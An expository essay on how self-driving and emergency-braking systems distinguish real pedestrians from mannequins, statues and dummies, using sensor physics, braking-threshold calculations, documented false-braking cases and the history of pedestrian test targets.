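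Detectors also have trouble with unusual poses. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) placed simulated people in poses such as crouching and kept the location, camera and lighting the same. The detector found fewer of the crouching people, and most of the gap remained after the comparison matched the heights of the boxes. Pose therefore evidently matters beyond making a crouching person shorter in the image. The detector was fine-tuned on only 200 images, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a car.

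A vision-language model, which takes an image and answers questions about it in words, could in principle use more of the scene. It might recognise a plinth, an inscription or a shop window and classify the figure as not alive. This would be a more flexible version of Salay and Czarnecki's rule about store windows. But the model would still have only the same ten pixels for the head, and a plinth is weak evidence because people sit and stand on plinths.

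### Depth and reflectivity in lidar data

Lidar measures the shape of a surface directly, but coarsely. If we assume that neighbouring laser beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they land about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres. A person or mannequin half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall then gets around 30 points, which is too few to show whether a hand has joints.

Lidar is much better at rejecting flat pictures, because the points on a poster lie on one plane and those on a person don't, at least at close range. Lidar could therefore have helped in the reported case of the driverless car that stopped for actors on a bus advertisement. It can usually reject a reflection in a shop window too, because the distance it measures doesn't match that of a person standing on the pavement. Statues and mannequins have real depth, so they pass both checks.

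The strength of the returned pulse depends on the surface, which on a dressed figure is mostly clothing. A black coat returns much less light than a reflective jacket, whether a person or a mannequin is wearing it. Bare skin is a partial exception because it contains water, which absorbs light strongly around 1,550 nanometres, one of the wavelengths that lidar makers use. At that wavelength a face should return less light than painted plastic, but at 50 metres it may get only a single point. Polished bronze reflects well but can look dark to the sensor, because it behaves partly like a mirror and sends much of the light off in other directions.

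### How strongly a body reflects radar

The *radar cross-section* measures how strongly an object reflects radar back to the sensor. It has the unit of an area, and engineers usually give it in decibels relative to one square metre (dBsm):

$$\sigma_{\text{dBsm}} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{\sigma}{1\ \text{m}^2}\right)$$

A radar cross-section of 0 dBsm equals one square metre, and −10 dBsm is a tenth of that. In *Backscattering Behavior of Vulnerable Road Users Based on High-Resolution RCS Measurements*, Abadpour, Marahrens and colleagues rotated a standing person 1.7 metres tall in front of a 78.5 GHz radar. The person's cross-section varied with the angle from −16.6 to 0 dBsm, so the strongest reflection was about 46 times the weakest. A dummy measured the same way reflected most from behind and least from the side, which usually faces the car when a pedestrian crosses.

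How does material compare with this? When a radar wave meets a thick, flat layer of a non-magnetic material head-on, the share of the power that bounces back depends on the material's permittivity *ε*, a number that describes how it responds to an electric field:

$$R = \left|\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon} - 1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 1}\right|^2$$

Ohio State University's patent document *Artificial Skin for Radar Mannequins* reports that dry human skin reflects about 34% as much power at 77 GHz as a perfect conductor, a difference of 4.68 dB. Bronze is very nearly a perfect conductor at this frequency. The values below for stone and plastic are rough because they are calculated from the formula with assumed permittivities of 6 and 3.

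| Thick, flat surface | Share of radar power reflected |
|---|---|
| bronze | nearly 100% |
| dry human skin | 34% |
| stone | about 18% |
| solid plastic | about 7% |

A bronze cast of a person should thus reflect about three times as strongly as the person, a small difference compared with the factor of 46 from turning round. Distance adds more variation, because waves that bounce off the road can nearly cancel the direct echo at some ranges. In *Polarimetric Radar Cross-Sections of Pedestrians at Automotive Radar Frequencies*, Deep, Held and colleagues (2019) calculated −10 to +5 dBsm over a single stride of a simulated walker. The top of their range is 5 dB above that of Abadpour and colleagues, so two accounts of real people differ by as much as skin and bronze do.

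A hollow plastic mannequin should reflect little radar, because a few millimetres of plastic let most of the wave through, which is why carmakers mount radar behind plastic bumpers. A steel rod or base plate inside the mannequin could reflect a good deal, though. Dry straw probably reflects weakly too, and more after rain. A faint echo from something that looks like a person might therefore suggest a mannequin or a scarecrow, but it might also suggest a child, so a rule that discounted weak echoes would discount small people first. Abadpour and colleagues measured five people and found the weakest reflections from the skinny one and the child-sized one. *Radar Cross Section Measurements of Pedestrian Dummies and Humans* (Joint Research Centre, 2013) reports that height has a significant effect, particularly at 77 GHz.

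The Joint Research Centre found that only very thick clothing changed the measurements much. Dressing a plastic mannequin in a winter coat therefore does not give it the echo of a human body.

Even a radar that produces a good image of a motionless body can still fail to distinguish a person from a dummy. Abadpour and colleagues used a lens to narrow their radar beam to 1.3 degrees, covering a patch of about 20 by 20 centimetres at nine metres, and scanned people one patch at a time. They could recover the positions and widths of the head, shoulders, elbows and knees to within 16 centimetres. They then scanned a foam dummy built to the size of one of the volunteers, and its reflections differed from the volunteer's by at most 2 dB for each part of the body. They wanted to show that a dummy can replace a person who would otherwise have to keep still for hours.

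### Micro-Doppler

Radar has one cue that depends on life more directly than echo strength does. A walking body doesn't move as one piece, and radar can measure the speeds of its parts. In the signal model that Deep and colleagues use, the wave travels to a point on the body and back, a total distance of 2*r*, so the phase of the echo is

$$\varphi(t) = -2\pi f_c \, \frac{2r(t)}{c}$$

where *f*<sub>c</sub> is the carrier frequency and *c* the speed of light. If the point approaches the sensor, *r* shrinks and the phase advances, which the radar registers as a higher frequency. The shift is the rate of change of the phase divided by 2π:

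$$f_D = \frac{1}{2\pi}\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = \frac{2 v f_c}{c}$$

Here *v* is the speed towards the sensor. At 77 GHz, a person who walks straight towards a stationary car at 5 km/h, or 1.39 metres per second, produces a shift of

$$f_D = \frac{2 \times 1.39 \times 77 \times 10^9}{3 \times 10^8} \approx 713\ \text{Hz}$$

When a person walks, each foot swings forward faster than the torso moves, then stops on the ground while the torso passes over it, so the Doppler shift of the foot's radar echo rises and falls with every step. The spread of shifts from the moving parts of a body is called *micro-Doppler*. Deep and colleagues recorded it from a man who walked from 15 metres to 2 metres in front of a fixed radar. His torso gave a strong signal at about 1.5 metres per second (770 Hz), and his arms and legs gave much weaker signals at up to about 5 metres per second (nearly 2,600 Hz). Some shifts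 were negative as limbs swung back.

A mannequin on a trolley can move at walking speed, but all of it moves at the same speed, so it lacks the rhythmic spread of speeds that a walking person produces. Abdulatif, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Micro-Doppler Based Human-Robot Classification Using Ensemble and Deep Learning Approaches*, used the same idea to tell people from robots in industrial settings. They fed maps of distance and speed from a 25 GHz radar directly into a neural network and compared it with classifiers that rely on hand-chosen features. A person walking at 5 km/h produces a Doppler shift of only 231 Hz at 25 GHz, so a 77 GHz radar has an advantage because the shift is about three times as large.

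A pedestrian's movements are harder to detect from a car than in these recordings, because only motion towards or away from the sensor produces a frequency shift, and the pedestrians at greatest risk are often crossing at right angles. If someone 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side walks across towards the car's lane at 5 km/h, only about a tenth of that speed is directed towards the car, and the torso's shift falls to about 71 Hz. A foot moving at 5 metres per second would give about 255 Hz. When the person is directly in front of the car, both shifts drop almost to zero. The car's own motion adds a far larger shift, over 7,000 Hz at 50 km/h for anything straight ahead, which the software has to subtract precisely to isolate the shift from the person's movement.

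Someone standing still produces almost no Doppler shift of their own. If breathing moves the chest 5 millimetres either side of its middle position 15 times a minute, the chest's top speed is about 8 millimetres per second, which gives a shift of 4 Hz. The radar that Deep and colleagues used cannot separate frequencies less than 15.9 Hz apart. A longer measurement would separate them better, but a full breath takes four seconds, which is all the time that SMIRK has before a collision. Deep and colleagues' radar also filtered out echoes with no shift, to remove the static surroundings. In a car, a filter that removes everything stationary relative to the ground would also remove a motionless person.

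Lifeless objects can also produce micro-Doppler. A scarecrow's sleeves produce it when they flap in the wind, though without the regular pattern of a walk, and some test dummies have motorized legs specifically to create it.

### Heat

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that surfaces give off. In total, a surface emits

$$M = 5.67 \times 10^{-8}\, \varepsilon_T\, T^4$$

watts per square metre, where *T* is its temperature in kelvin and *ε*<sub>T</sub> its emissivity, which is close to 1 for skin and much lower for polished metal. A face at 33 °C emits about 37% more than a mannequin's at 10 °C, if the emissivities are the same. This is a large difference, and it doesn't depend on movement or daylight. On a cold night, thermal imaging is probably the best single way to recognise that a motionless figure is alive.

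A thermal camera's advantage shrinks quickly on a warm day. If the air and the mannequin are at 30 °C, a person's face emits only about 4% more infrared than the mannequin. Afternoon sun can heat a dark bronze statue well above skin temperature, and stone stays warm for hours after sunset. In winter, the person can be hard to detect. A thick coat keeps heat in, so its outer surface is not much warmer than the air, and someone in a hood and gloves facing away from the road shows the camera hardly any skin.

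Ordinary window glass blocks the infrared wavelengths that thermal cameras generally use. A figure that shows up clearly on a normal camera but not on a thermal one may therefore be behind a shop window, where it can't get into the road. But it could also be a person behind the glass wall of a bus shelter, who can step into the road, so this test can't reliably identify shop mannequins. Most cars also don't have a thermal camera.

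### People who fail the tests

Owner's manuals acknowledge that real people can lack the features a system looks for. CarAdvice's *AEB* reproduces a list from a Toyota manual of pedestrians whom the car, which combined a radar and a camera, might not detect. It includes:

- people shorter than 1 metre or taller than 2 metres
- people in oversized clothing such as a raincoat, or partly hidden by luggage or an umbrella
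- people who are bending forward or squatting
- people in the dark, in very bright white clothes, or in clothes that match the background
- people near a wall, fence or guardrail, or standing on metal such as a manhole cover
- people who walk fast or change speed abruptly

CarAdvice adds that most brands have similar lists, and newer systems may well do better. Most of the items concern the outline or contrast that a camera needs. The manhole cover is probably a radar problem, since metal in the road returns its own echo, which the software may not separate from the person's. The height limits show the risk of using size to filter out human-shaped objects, since a one-metre minimum would exclude toddlers as well as garden statues.

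Toyota's list covers missed people, while Kia's manuals warn of both missed people and objects mistaken for people. We would expect both errors if people and human-shaped objects overlap in the data.

The sensor readings of people and statues overlap most when a street performer poses as a statue. A performer in bronze paint and a stiff costume gives the camera the colour, texture and pose of a statue, often on a plinth. Lidar measures a human shape either way. The radar echo is within the normal range for people, but a bronze statue's often is too, and standing still suppresses the performer's micro-Doppler signal. On a cold day a thermal camera should distinguish the performer from a statue, although metallic paint can emit less infrared than bare skin and make a face look cooler than it is. Unlike a statue, the performer may step down into the road at any moment. Such performers are rare,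 but people waiting at a kerb in thick coats, reading their phones, share most of these features and are very common.

### When a cue can justify discounting a figure

Signs of a living body, such as a walking rhythm in the radar signal or a warm face on a cold night, are strong evidence that a person is there. Their absence is much weaker evidence that no one is there, because many people don't show these signs at any given moment.

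How weak depends on how many people and how many human-shaped objects a car meets. The odds that a figure is a person change with each cue as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{person} \mid \text{cue})}{P(\text{object} \mid \text{cue})} = \frac{P(\text{person})}{P(\text{object})} \times \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{person})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{object})}$$

Suppose, with invented but not absurd numbers, that a car meets 1,000 people beside the road for every mannequin or statue. Every mannequin is still, and so is one person in five, so the odds are 200 to 1 that a still figure is a person. Suppose the car also has a thermal camera, and on a winter evening every mannequin looks cold, as does one person in 20 because of a hood or a thick coat. The odds that a still, cold-looking figure is a person are then 10 to 1. This calculation assumes that standing still and looking cold are independent among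 people. They aren't quite, since people waiting for a bus in winter tend both to stand still and to wrap up, so the true odds of a person would be higher.

Geometry works better because some measurements rule out a person in the road. A system can discount a figure if reliable measurements show that it is flat, four metres tall, or fixed to a wall well above the ground. These checks can exclude posters, monuments and shop signs, but not a life-size figure standing on the pavement.

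Repetition is the most useful cue for identifying a permanent statue. A car, or several cars that share a map, may record the same shape in the same spot and posture on different days and at different hours, which would almost never happen with a person. If the chance of it happening with a person is one in 10,000, odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a person become 1,000 to 1 against. Even then, the map is grounds for discounting only the space the statue occupies. Someone leaning against the plinth is a new object, and the software has to detect that person next to a shape it has learned to disregard.

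A map doesn't help with a mannequin that a shopkeeper puts out in the morning and takes in at night, or with a scarecrow that the car passes once on a country road. If such a figure is life-size and stands on the ground, the car can rely only on what its sensors detect at that moment, and given the numbers above, it should still assume the figure is a person.

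## Whether the car should brake for a human-shaped object

Assuming that every life-size figure is a person doesn't settle whether the car should brake, since it drives past people all day without braking. Knowing that the figure is a mannequin isn't enough either, because a mannequin lying across the lane is still an obstacle. The label "pedestrian" combines four questions: whether something is there, whether it is in the car's path, whether it might move, and whether it is a person. One label works well for someone crossing the road because all four answers are yes, but for a human-shaped object some answers may be yes and others no.

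| | Something there? | In the path? | Might it move? | A person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| someone crossing the road | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| someone waiting at the kerb | yes | no | yes | yes |
| bronze statue fallen off a lorry into the lane | yes | yes | no | no |
| shop mannequin on the pavement | yes | no | only if it falls over | no |
| humanoid robot walking along the pavement | yes | not yet | yes | no |

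The car must avoid the statue in the lane whatever its class, since hitting a life-size bronze could injure the people inside.

### Cars that brake only for certain classes

Software can work out whether something solid is in the path without knowing what it is. Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking*, which documents a module of an open-source self-driving system, shows how. The module predicts the car's path in small time steps from its speed *v* and its turning rate *ω*:

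$$x_{k+1} = x_k + v\cos(\theta_k)\,dt \qquad y_{k+1} = y_k + v\sin(\theta_k)\,dt \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \omega\,dt$$

Here *x* and *y* are the car's position and *θ* is its heading. The module then collects obstacles, estimates the speed of the closest one, checks for a collision and signals an emergency stop. It can take the obstacles from classified objects or directly from the sensor's point cloud. If it uses only the point cloud, it treats a statue, a wardrobe and a person the same way.

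Many cars on sale brake for fewer kinds of object. Transport Canada's *How this technology works* says that only some of the more advanced braking systems detect pedestrians, cyclists or large animals. One new owner in Japan tested the automatic brake by driving at cardboard boxes stacked in the parking space at home, and the car hit them and got scratched. The speed may have been wrong for the system, but AFTC's *自動ブレーキの作動を自分でテストすることは危険です!!* (2017), a consumer notice about the case, also points out that some systems detect only cars while others detect pedestrians too. Hongqi, a Chinese carmaker, warns in its HS7 manual that the brake may not identify riders, or vehicles with unusual decoration.

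A Volvo employee once drove an XC60 into a group of people at a demonstration, believing the car would detect them and brake. According to the Irish Examiner's *It's unlucky 13 as another driverless car crashes in tests*, the car had no pedestrian detection, and the driver accelerated so hard that he would have overridden it even if it had been fitted.

Engineers tie braking to an object's class because harmless metal can produce a strong radar echo. Fortune (2016) repeats Tesla's example of a soda can, whose concave bottom may look like a large and dangerous object to radar. Braking for every such echo would be intolerable. But a car that brakes only for vehicles and pedestrians will brake for a mannequin in the lane only if the detector misclassifies it as a person, so a more accurate detector would make the car more likely to hit the mannequin.

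If a car brakes for any solid object in its path, classifying the object as a person matters mainly at the kerb. Someone who stands one metre outside the path and sets off at 5 km/h reaches it in about 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph covers nearly ten metres. A car that predicts a person may step out can slow down beforehand or brake at the first movement, rather than travelling those ten metres before it starts to brake.

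### The braking threshold

How sure must the car be that a figure is a person before it brakes? Suppose that the car will hit the figure unless it brakes, and that braking prevents any harm from the collision. Let *p* be the probability that the figure is a person, *C*<sub>hit</sub> the harm from hitting a person, and *C*<sub>false</sub> the harm from a needless stop. Assume for now that hitting a figure that isn't a person does no harm, which is roughly true of a cardboard one.

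If the car drives on, the expected cost is *p* × *C*<sub>hit</sub>. If it brakes, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>false</sub>. Braking is cheaper when

$$p\,C_{\text{hit}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{hit}}}$$

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability that the figure is a person exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Suppose the perception system assigns a 99% probability that a figure is a mannequin. If a needless stop counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 10 units from driving on and 0.99 from braking, so the car should still brake. The probability of a mannequin would have to be about 99.9% to justify driving on.

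The ratio of 1,000 is an assumption, and people will disagree about it. A ratio of 100 would put the threshold at 1%, and a ratio of 10,000 would put it at 0.01%. All of these are far below 50%, the threshold for a program that picks the more likely class.

For a heavy object the case for braking is stronger still. If *C*<sub>obj</sub> is the cost of hitting the object, the car should brake when

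$$p\,C_{\text{hit}} + (1-p)\,C_{\text{obj}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$$

The car should brake for a bronze statue even when the probability *p* that it is a person is zero, because hitting it would be worse than stopping needlessly. *p* matters only for objects that the car could strike without much damage.

At the kerb the sum comes out differently, because most people who stand there stay there. Suppose that one in 10,000 steps out in front of any given car. Even if the figure is certainly a person, the chance of a collision is then only 0.01%, well under the 0.1% that would justify a hard stop. That is as it should be, or no car would ever get down a shopping street. Easing off the speed is much cheaper, though. If slowing slightly costs a hundredth of a needless hard stop and prevents half the harm when someone does step out, it is worthwhile when

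$$p > \frac{C_{\text{slow}}}{0.0001 \times 0.5 \times C_{\text{hit}}} = \frac{0.01}{0.0001 \times 0.5 \times 1000} = 20\%$$

With these invented numbers, the car should slow for a figure beside the road only if it is at least 20% likely to be a person, but should brake hard for a figure in the lane if that likelihood is at least 0.1%. It therefore takes much less evidence that a figure is a mannequin to justify changing how the car passes it than to justify driving into it. The motionless, cold-looking figure on a winter evening is far above both thresholds, with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of its being a person.

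### Documented needless braking

The documented cases nearest to this subject involve pictures, shadows and roadside objects more than statues. In one example, described in the *改善箇所説明図* from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), an unsuitable control program misidentified objects or shadows ahead as pedestrians and applied a fairly strong warning brake. The ministry was concerned that this could prompt drivers to brake sharply. In the corrected program, a pedestrian detected only by the camera no longer triggers the warning brake. This change addresses the shadows, but it also removes the warning brake for a real pedestrian whom the radar misses, and a bronze statue would easily pass the radar check.

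One driverless car stopped for actors on a London bus advertisement, and in China a Li L9, a large SUV, braked for vans on a billboard, according to The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car*. Another vehicle reportedly ran into the back of the L9, and the maker confirmed the misidentification. Years earlier, according to Prospect's *The driverless car delusion*, test cars stopped suddenly for things like a plastic bag blowing across the road, and drivers behind them who saw no danger ran into several of the cars.

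Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found that driverless cars often make dangerous stops for harmless objects beside the road. American regulators also spent four years investigating needless braking by Teslas. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its cars in 2025 after a federal investigation into abrupt braking.

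These cases show that *C*<sub>false</sub> is not trivial, but they don't give a rate for human-shaped objects. Carmakers have objected that the new American rule will make the problem worse, as Boigon (2024) reported in *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives*. They have an interest in a looser rule, but they may still be right.

### Where the threshold needs correcting

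Braking doesn't always prevent the harm. The child in the Santa Monica collision had just got out of a car in a queue, according to NTSB, the American accident investigators. By Waymo's figures, braking removed at least 87% of the taxi's kinetic energy before the impact. Energy is only a rough guide to injury, but suppose that braking prevents a share *e* of the harm and that a hard stop has the same cost whether or not a person is there. The rule becomes

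$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{e\,C_{\text{hit}}}$$

With a cost ratio of 1,000, the threshold is 0.115% when *e* is 0.87 and 0.2% when *e* is 0.5. Imperfect braking therefore makes little difference unless the car is so close that braking achieves almost nothing.

Hard braking can injure the person in the car even when the car is right to stop. SlashGear mentions a Waymo test driver who needed 175 days off work after the car braked for children in its path. The story is based on injury records obtained by TechCrunch, which list at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* adds that the cars braked hard for no clear reason in at least two incidents, and that Zoox's cars sometimes braked for debris that wasn't there.

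Traffic behind can change the braking threshold more than imperfect braking does. The self-driving bus in Gothenburg stopped in 2.84 seconds, according to The Machine Record, an average deceleration of 2.6 metres per second squared. That is much gentler than a car's full emergency stop, but the tram behind still ran into it. If a close follower makes a needless stop ten times as harmful, the threshold rises from a 0.1% chance that the object is a person to about 1%, and the figure that is 99% likely to be a mannequin is almost exactly at that threshold. A car that monitors the road behind could use a higher threshold when another vehicle is following closely, or start braking earlier and more gently. It still shouldn't drive into something that is probably a person just because a lorry is too close behind.

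The formula also treats every encounter as a separate case. If a car stops for 1,000 different figures, each with a 1% chance of being a person, it makes about 990 needless stops and avoids hitting about ten people. That is worthwhile if hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly. But if the car stops for the same statue 1,000 times, every stop is needless. It should lower its 1% estimate after the first few visits, and it needs a memory to do that.

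Needless stops may also lead drivers to switch the function off. Gong and Wang (2026), in *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, a thesis on city buses, warn that false positives cause harsh braking and reduce acceptance. If pedestrian braking prevents one collision per 10,000 cars over the cars' lifetimes, a driver who turns it off adds an expected loss of a ten-thousandth of *C*<sub>hit</sub>, or a tenth of *C*<sub>false</sub>. Even if every needless stop led to a switch-off, *C*<sub>false</sub> would rise by only 10%. The increase would be larger if the same switch also disabled braking for other cars. But I suspect that carmakers' reactions matter more than drivers', since a software change like the one in Japan alters the braking of a whole fleet at once.

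The most serious practical weakness is that a detector's confidence score is usually not a probability. A score is *calibrated* if, among all figures that receive a score of *s*, a share *s* really are people:

$$P(\text{person} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

If a classifier rates figures 99.95% likely to be mannequins but is right about only 99% of them, one in 100 of the figures the car drives at will be a person. Detectors also tend to discard weak detections well above a threshold of 0.1%. The cut-off that Vassilev and colleagues used for stop signs is 200 times that threshold, and a braking system that copied it would discard the doubtful figures for which the cost calculation recommends a stop. Engineers would need to check about 3,000 different rejected figures, and find no person among them, to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is a person.

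### Three possible requirements

Developers can require the detector to label every human-shaped object a pedestrian, put such objects in a separate class that the planner (the software that chooses the car's speed and path) treats as possible people, or reject them as background. The table assumes that the car also brakes for any solid object in its path.

| Requirement | Mannequin standing on the pavement | Motionless person at the kerb | Walking humanoid robot |
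|---|---|---|---|
| label as pedestrian | slows each time, in case it steps out | slows | slows and predicts a walking path |
| own class, possible person | slows until there is strong evidence that it is an object | slows, even if the detector picks the wrong class | slows and predicts a walking path, if the class allows for movement |
| reject as background | passes at normal speed | slows only if the detector recognises a person | passes at normal speed and brakes once the robot is in the lane |

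Classifying every human-shaped object as a pedestrian is simpler, because the detector needs no cue that separates plastic from skin, and none of the available cues is reliable for someone standing still. It also protects people who look odd. Waymo (2019) wanted its cars to recognise pedestrians at Halloween, even one dressed as a spider with eight arms, and training a detector to reject strange figures would make that harder. One drawback is that cars will sometimes slow needlessly beside clothes shops. A more awkward one is that if a car can't avoid both a mannequin and a child, it has no basis for choosing to hit the mannequin, since it classifies both as pedestrians.

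A separate class keeps that information and lets engineers count errors on people and on mannequins separately, which a merged label prevents. The planner can then work with probabilities. In *Driving Through Ghosts*, Buhler, Gaidon and colleagues (2020) did something similar for false detections in general. They put the detector's uncertain output into a grid seen from above, with probabilities in place of firm labels, and trained a planner to imitate expert drivers using that grid. In a simulator, the planner coped with false detections that would otherwise have caused crashes or excessive caution. They didn't test it on mannequins in a street, and a planner that learns from experts who ignore mannequins might also learn to ignore people who resemble them. This is the main danger of a separate class, which is harmless only as long as the planner treats its members as possible people.

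There is a good case for rejecting mannequins as background if a separate obstacle check stops the car for anything solid in its lane. The pedestrian label then adds only the expectation that a figure will move, which a mannequin won't do. Rejecting mannequins gives drivers a smoother ride and traffic behind fewer surprises. But the detector may also reject a motionless person by mistake. The car then doesn't slow, and if the person steps out, it has lost the ten metres calculated earlier. In a car without the obstacle check, the same mistake could mean no braking at all.

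Humanoid robots strengthen the case against the background rule. A walking robot isn't a person, so by strict definition it belongs with the statues, but it can step off a kerb and may weigh as much as a teenager. Its resemblance to a pedestrian helps the car predict its path, and the fact that it is a machine hardly matters for that purpose. A rule that rejected robots would also put someone in a robot costume at risk. The car should distinguish between machines and people only when it must choose what to hit.

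On balance, a separate class for human-shaped objects is the best of the three options if the car's planner can use it. A simple braking system that only distinguishes pedestrians from everything else should classify human-shaped objects as pedestrians.

### Remembering statues on a map

A car that slows for the same statue every morning could learn not to. Tesla announced a memory of this kind for radar in 2016, and CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016) reproduces the plan:

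1. The cars record where road signs, bridges and other stationary objects are, without acting on them.
2. Each car's computer compares the moments when it would have braked with what the driver did.
3. If several cars drive safely past an object, Tesla adds it to a list of harmless objects, each tied to its coordinates.
4. Once the data suggest that needless braking would be rare, the cars begin to brake mildly on radar alone, even if the camera has noticed nothing.

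The plan addressed the problem of overhead signs, which can appear to be straight ahead where the road dips. Neither the map nor the satellite position is accurate enough in height to show that the car will pass underneath. ITPro's *How Tesla's Autopilot radar will now learn from human drivers* quotes Tesla as saying that needless braking would "at best be very annoying and at worst cause injury".

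When cars drive safely past a figure beside the road, that is only weak evidence that the figure isn't a person. Several cars will also drive safely past a bus stop where somebody is always waiting, and a careless version of the rule would add the bus stop to the list of things the car needn't brake for. Inverse's *Radar in Tesla's Autopilot Update will See Beyond Human Eyes* adds the condition that the roads stay the same. That condition can fail if, for example, a council removes a statue for cleaning and a child climbs onto the empty plinth.

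The car should therefore store the statue's shape as well as its location. When the car returns, it compares new measurements with the stored surface and treats anything in front of that surface, beside it or missing from it as a change. This works well for someone standing a metre in front of the statue, because lidar measures the nearer surface, but badly for someone sitting in a bronze figure's lap. At 50 metres, lidar points may be 17 centimetres apart, and an error of similar size in the car's estimate of its own position could hide a small person against the bronze. If the car can't confirm a close match, it should go back to treating the figure as a possible person, even though this means slowing down.

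A car that remembers a statue can reasonably predict that it won't step into the road, but the car should not ignore anything solid in its lane. On a bend, the car's predicted path may briefly run through a statue on the pavement. Using the map to correct that path to the true curve of the road avoids a needless stop without deleting the statue, or anyone standing next to it, from the car's detected objects.

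### A sample requirement and its evidence

Czarnecki and Salay ask for perception requirements that state a detection range, a time limit and a limit on uncertainty for each driving scenario, and that cover conditions such as lighting, clothing and partial concealment. For a car on town streets at up to 30 mph, such a requirement could read:

The car must brake for any solid object taller than 15 centimetres in its path, whatever its class. By day and by night, the perception system must report every human figure within 3 metres of the path, in any clothing or posture, from 55 metres away. If something hides the figure until later, the system must report it within 0.3 seconds of its coming into view. The planner must allow for the figure stepping into the path unless it is less than 1% likely to be a person and cannot move by itself. A stored map may lower the estimated probability that a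 figure is a person only if its shape matches the stored one, and the map must never cancel braking for an object in the path. The car must make no more than one needless emergency stop per 100,000 kilometres.

The numbers are illustrative. The 55 metres is slightly more than the 51 metres a car needs to stop from 30 mph on a wet road. The 1% threshold is much stricter than the 20% from the kerb calculation because the scores may be poorly calibrated and the estimates of harm are guesses.

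To check the first clause, engineers can disable the classifier on a test track and drive the car at a fallen mannequin, a plaster statue and a wardrobe. If the car stops only with the classifier running, its braking depends on the label. To check the second clause, they need volunteers at the roadside: people in thick coats, wheelchair users, people crouching, people in costume and some who pose as statues. Engineers should report the miss rate for each group, because an average can hide a group that the detector often misses.

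Verifying the 1% requires recordings from ordinary roads, because in staged scenes the organisers choose how many people and mannequins take part. Reviewers can use later, closer images to identify each figure the car discounted. If 300 such figures include no person, the true share of people is below 1% with 95% confidence. If one turns out to be a person, reviewers need about 475 figures to support the same claim. Repeated passes of one statue count as a single figure, even if there are 300 of them. To test the map clause, a volunteer can stand beside a mapped statue, in front of it, and in its place after a crew has removed it.

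Road recordings can also be used to check that a car meets the limit on needless stops. About 300,000 kilometres without one would support that claim at 95% confidence. Gong and Wang developed a way to search recorded bus data for needless braking, using the time to collision as a check. Some stops are hard to judge because a cautious driver might also have braked. In *Experimental Study of the Test Scenarios for Evaluating False Reaction*, Kojima and Hatano (2021) built scenes from the limitations that carmakers list in owner's manuals, tried them with real cars, and then had ordinary drivers drive through the same situations. If a car stops hard for a shop mannequin where those drivers keep a steady speed, the stop is needless.

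## How a pedestrian dummy is built

A pedestrian dummy has to look like a person to every sensor on the car, yet survive repeated collisions and leave the car undamaged. These aims conflict because a dummy as heavy and full of water as a person would wreck the front of the car. Builders therefore use light foam or air, which reflect very little radar by themselves.

Volvo faced this conflict in September 2010, when it demonstrated its new pedestrian braking to journalists near Verona. *Volvo in another safety demo blunder* (Dowling, 2010) describes the dummy as an inflatable figure on a sandbag. The car's camera recognised the human outline, but the radar waves passed through the air-filled plastic. Volvo's engineers had therefore hidden a 10-centimetre plastic panel, covered in aluminium foil, in the sandbag. After more than 650 demonstrations in four weeks, the wind blew the dummy over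 just before the last group's first run. The car then knocked it down in three of ten runs. Volvo blamed the panel, which no longer faced the car properly after the fall, and a tractor in the background that gave a stronger radar echo than the dummy.

A bad angle can certainly matter that much. A flat metal plate that faces a radar squarely has a radar cross-section of

$$\sigma = \frac{4\pi A^2}{\lambda^2}$$

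where *A* is its area and *λ* the wavelength. If Volvo's panel was flat and 10 centimetres square, and the radar worked at 77 GHz, this comes to about 83 square metres, some 300 times a person's average. If the panel turns 10 degrees to one side, it sends at most about 0.1 square metres' worth back to the radar, which is less than a person does. The sand would weaken both echoes.

Volvo's explanation is still incomplete. The videos show the tractor behind the dummy in only one of the three failed runs, and the car stopped in seven other runs after the fall. Perhaps the panel shifted each time someone stood the dummy back up. Volvo also insisted that the system worked on people, and its safety expert Jonas Tisell had stood in front of the car during development. He may well be right that the failed runs show little about how the car would respond to a person, but the successful runs also show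 little, because the radar was measuring a piece of foil in a bag.

### Choosing a body and a pose

Today's dummies come from work that European carmakers, suppliers, insurers and laboratories did around 2012. They were preparing for Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, to start testing automatic braking for pedestrians. Lemmen, Stoll and colleagues describe in *Evaluation of Pedestrian Targets for Use in Automomous Emergengy Brake System Testing* how several groups, including the EU-funded project AsPeCSS, put together a common specification.

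The groups chose two bodies, an average man and a child of six or seven. Lemmen and colleagues admit that they did this "without further justification", such as evidence from accident surveys. The sizes seemed reasonable, and body measurements for them were easy to find. AsPeCSS took the exact dimensions from an engineering handbook, another group took them from body-modelling software, and a third used off-the-shelf mannequins. The adult is in mid-stride and leans forward by about 5 degrees, as people do when they walk, while the child is running.

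In July 2012, engineers met at BASt, the German federal highway research institute, to test 12 dummies, seven adults and five children, all in the same jeans and shirt. They used 16 vehicles with different sensors and marked each dummy from 1 (very good, comparable to a human) to 4 (not comparable), based on the sensor readings and whether the systems triggered. The dummies closest to the draft specification generally got the best marks. Pose made a particular difference, and the vehicles tended to recognise the child dummies less well than the adult ones. The engineers had not controlled the background well, so some of the differences may be due to what was behind the dummy.

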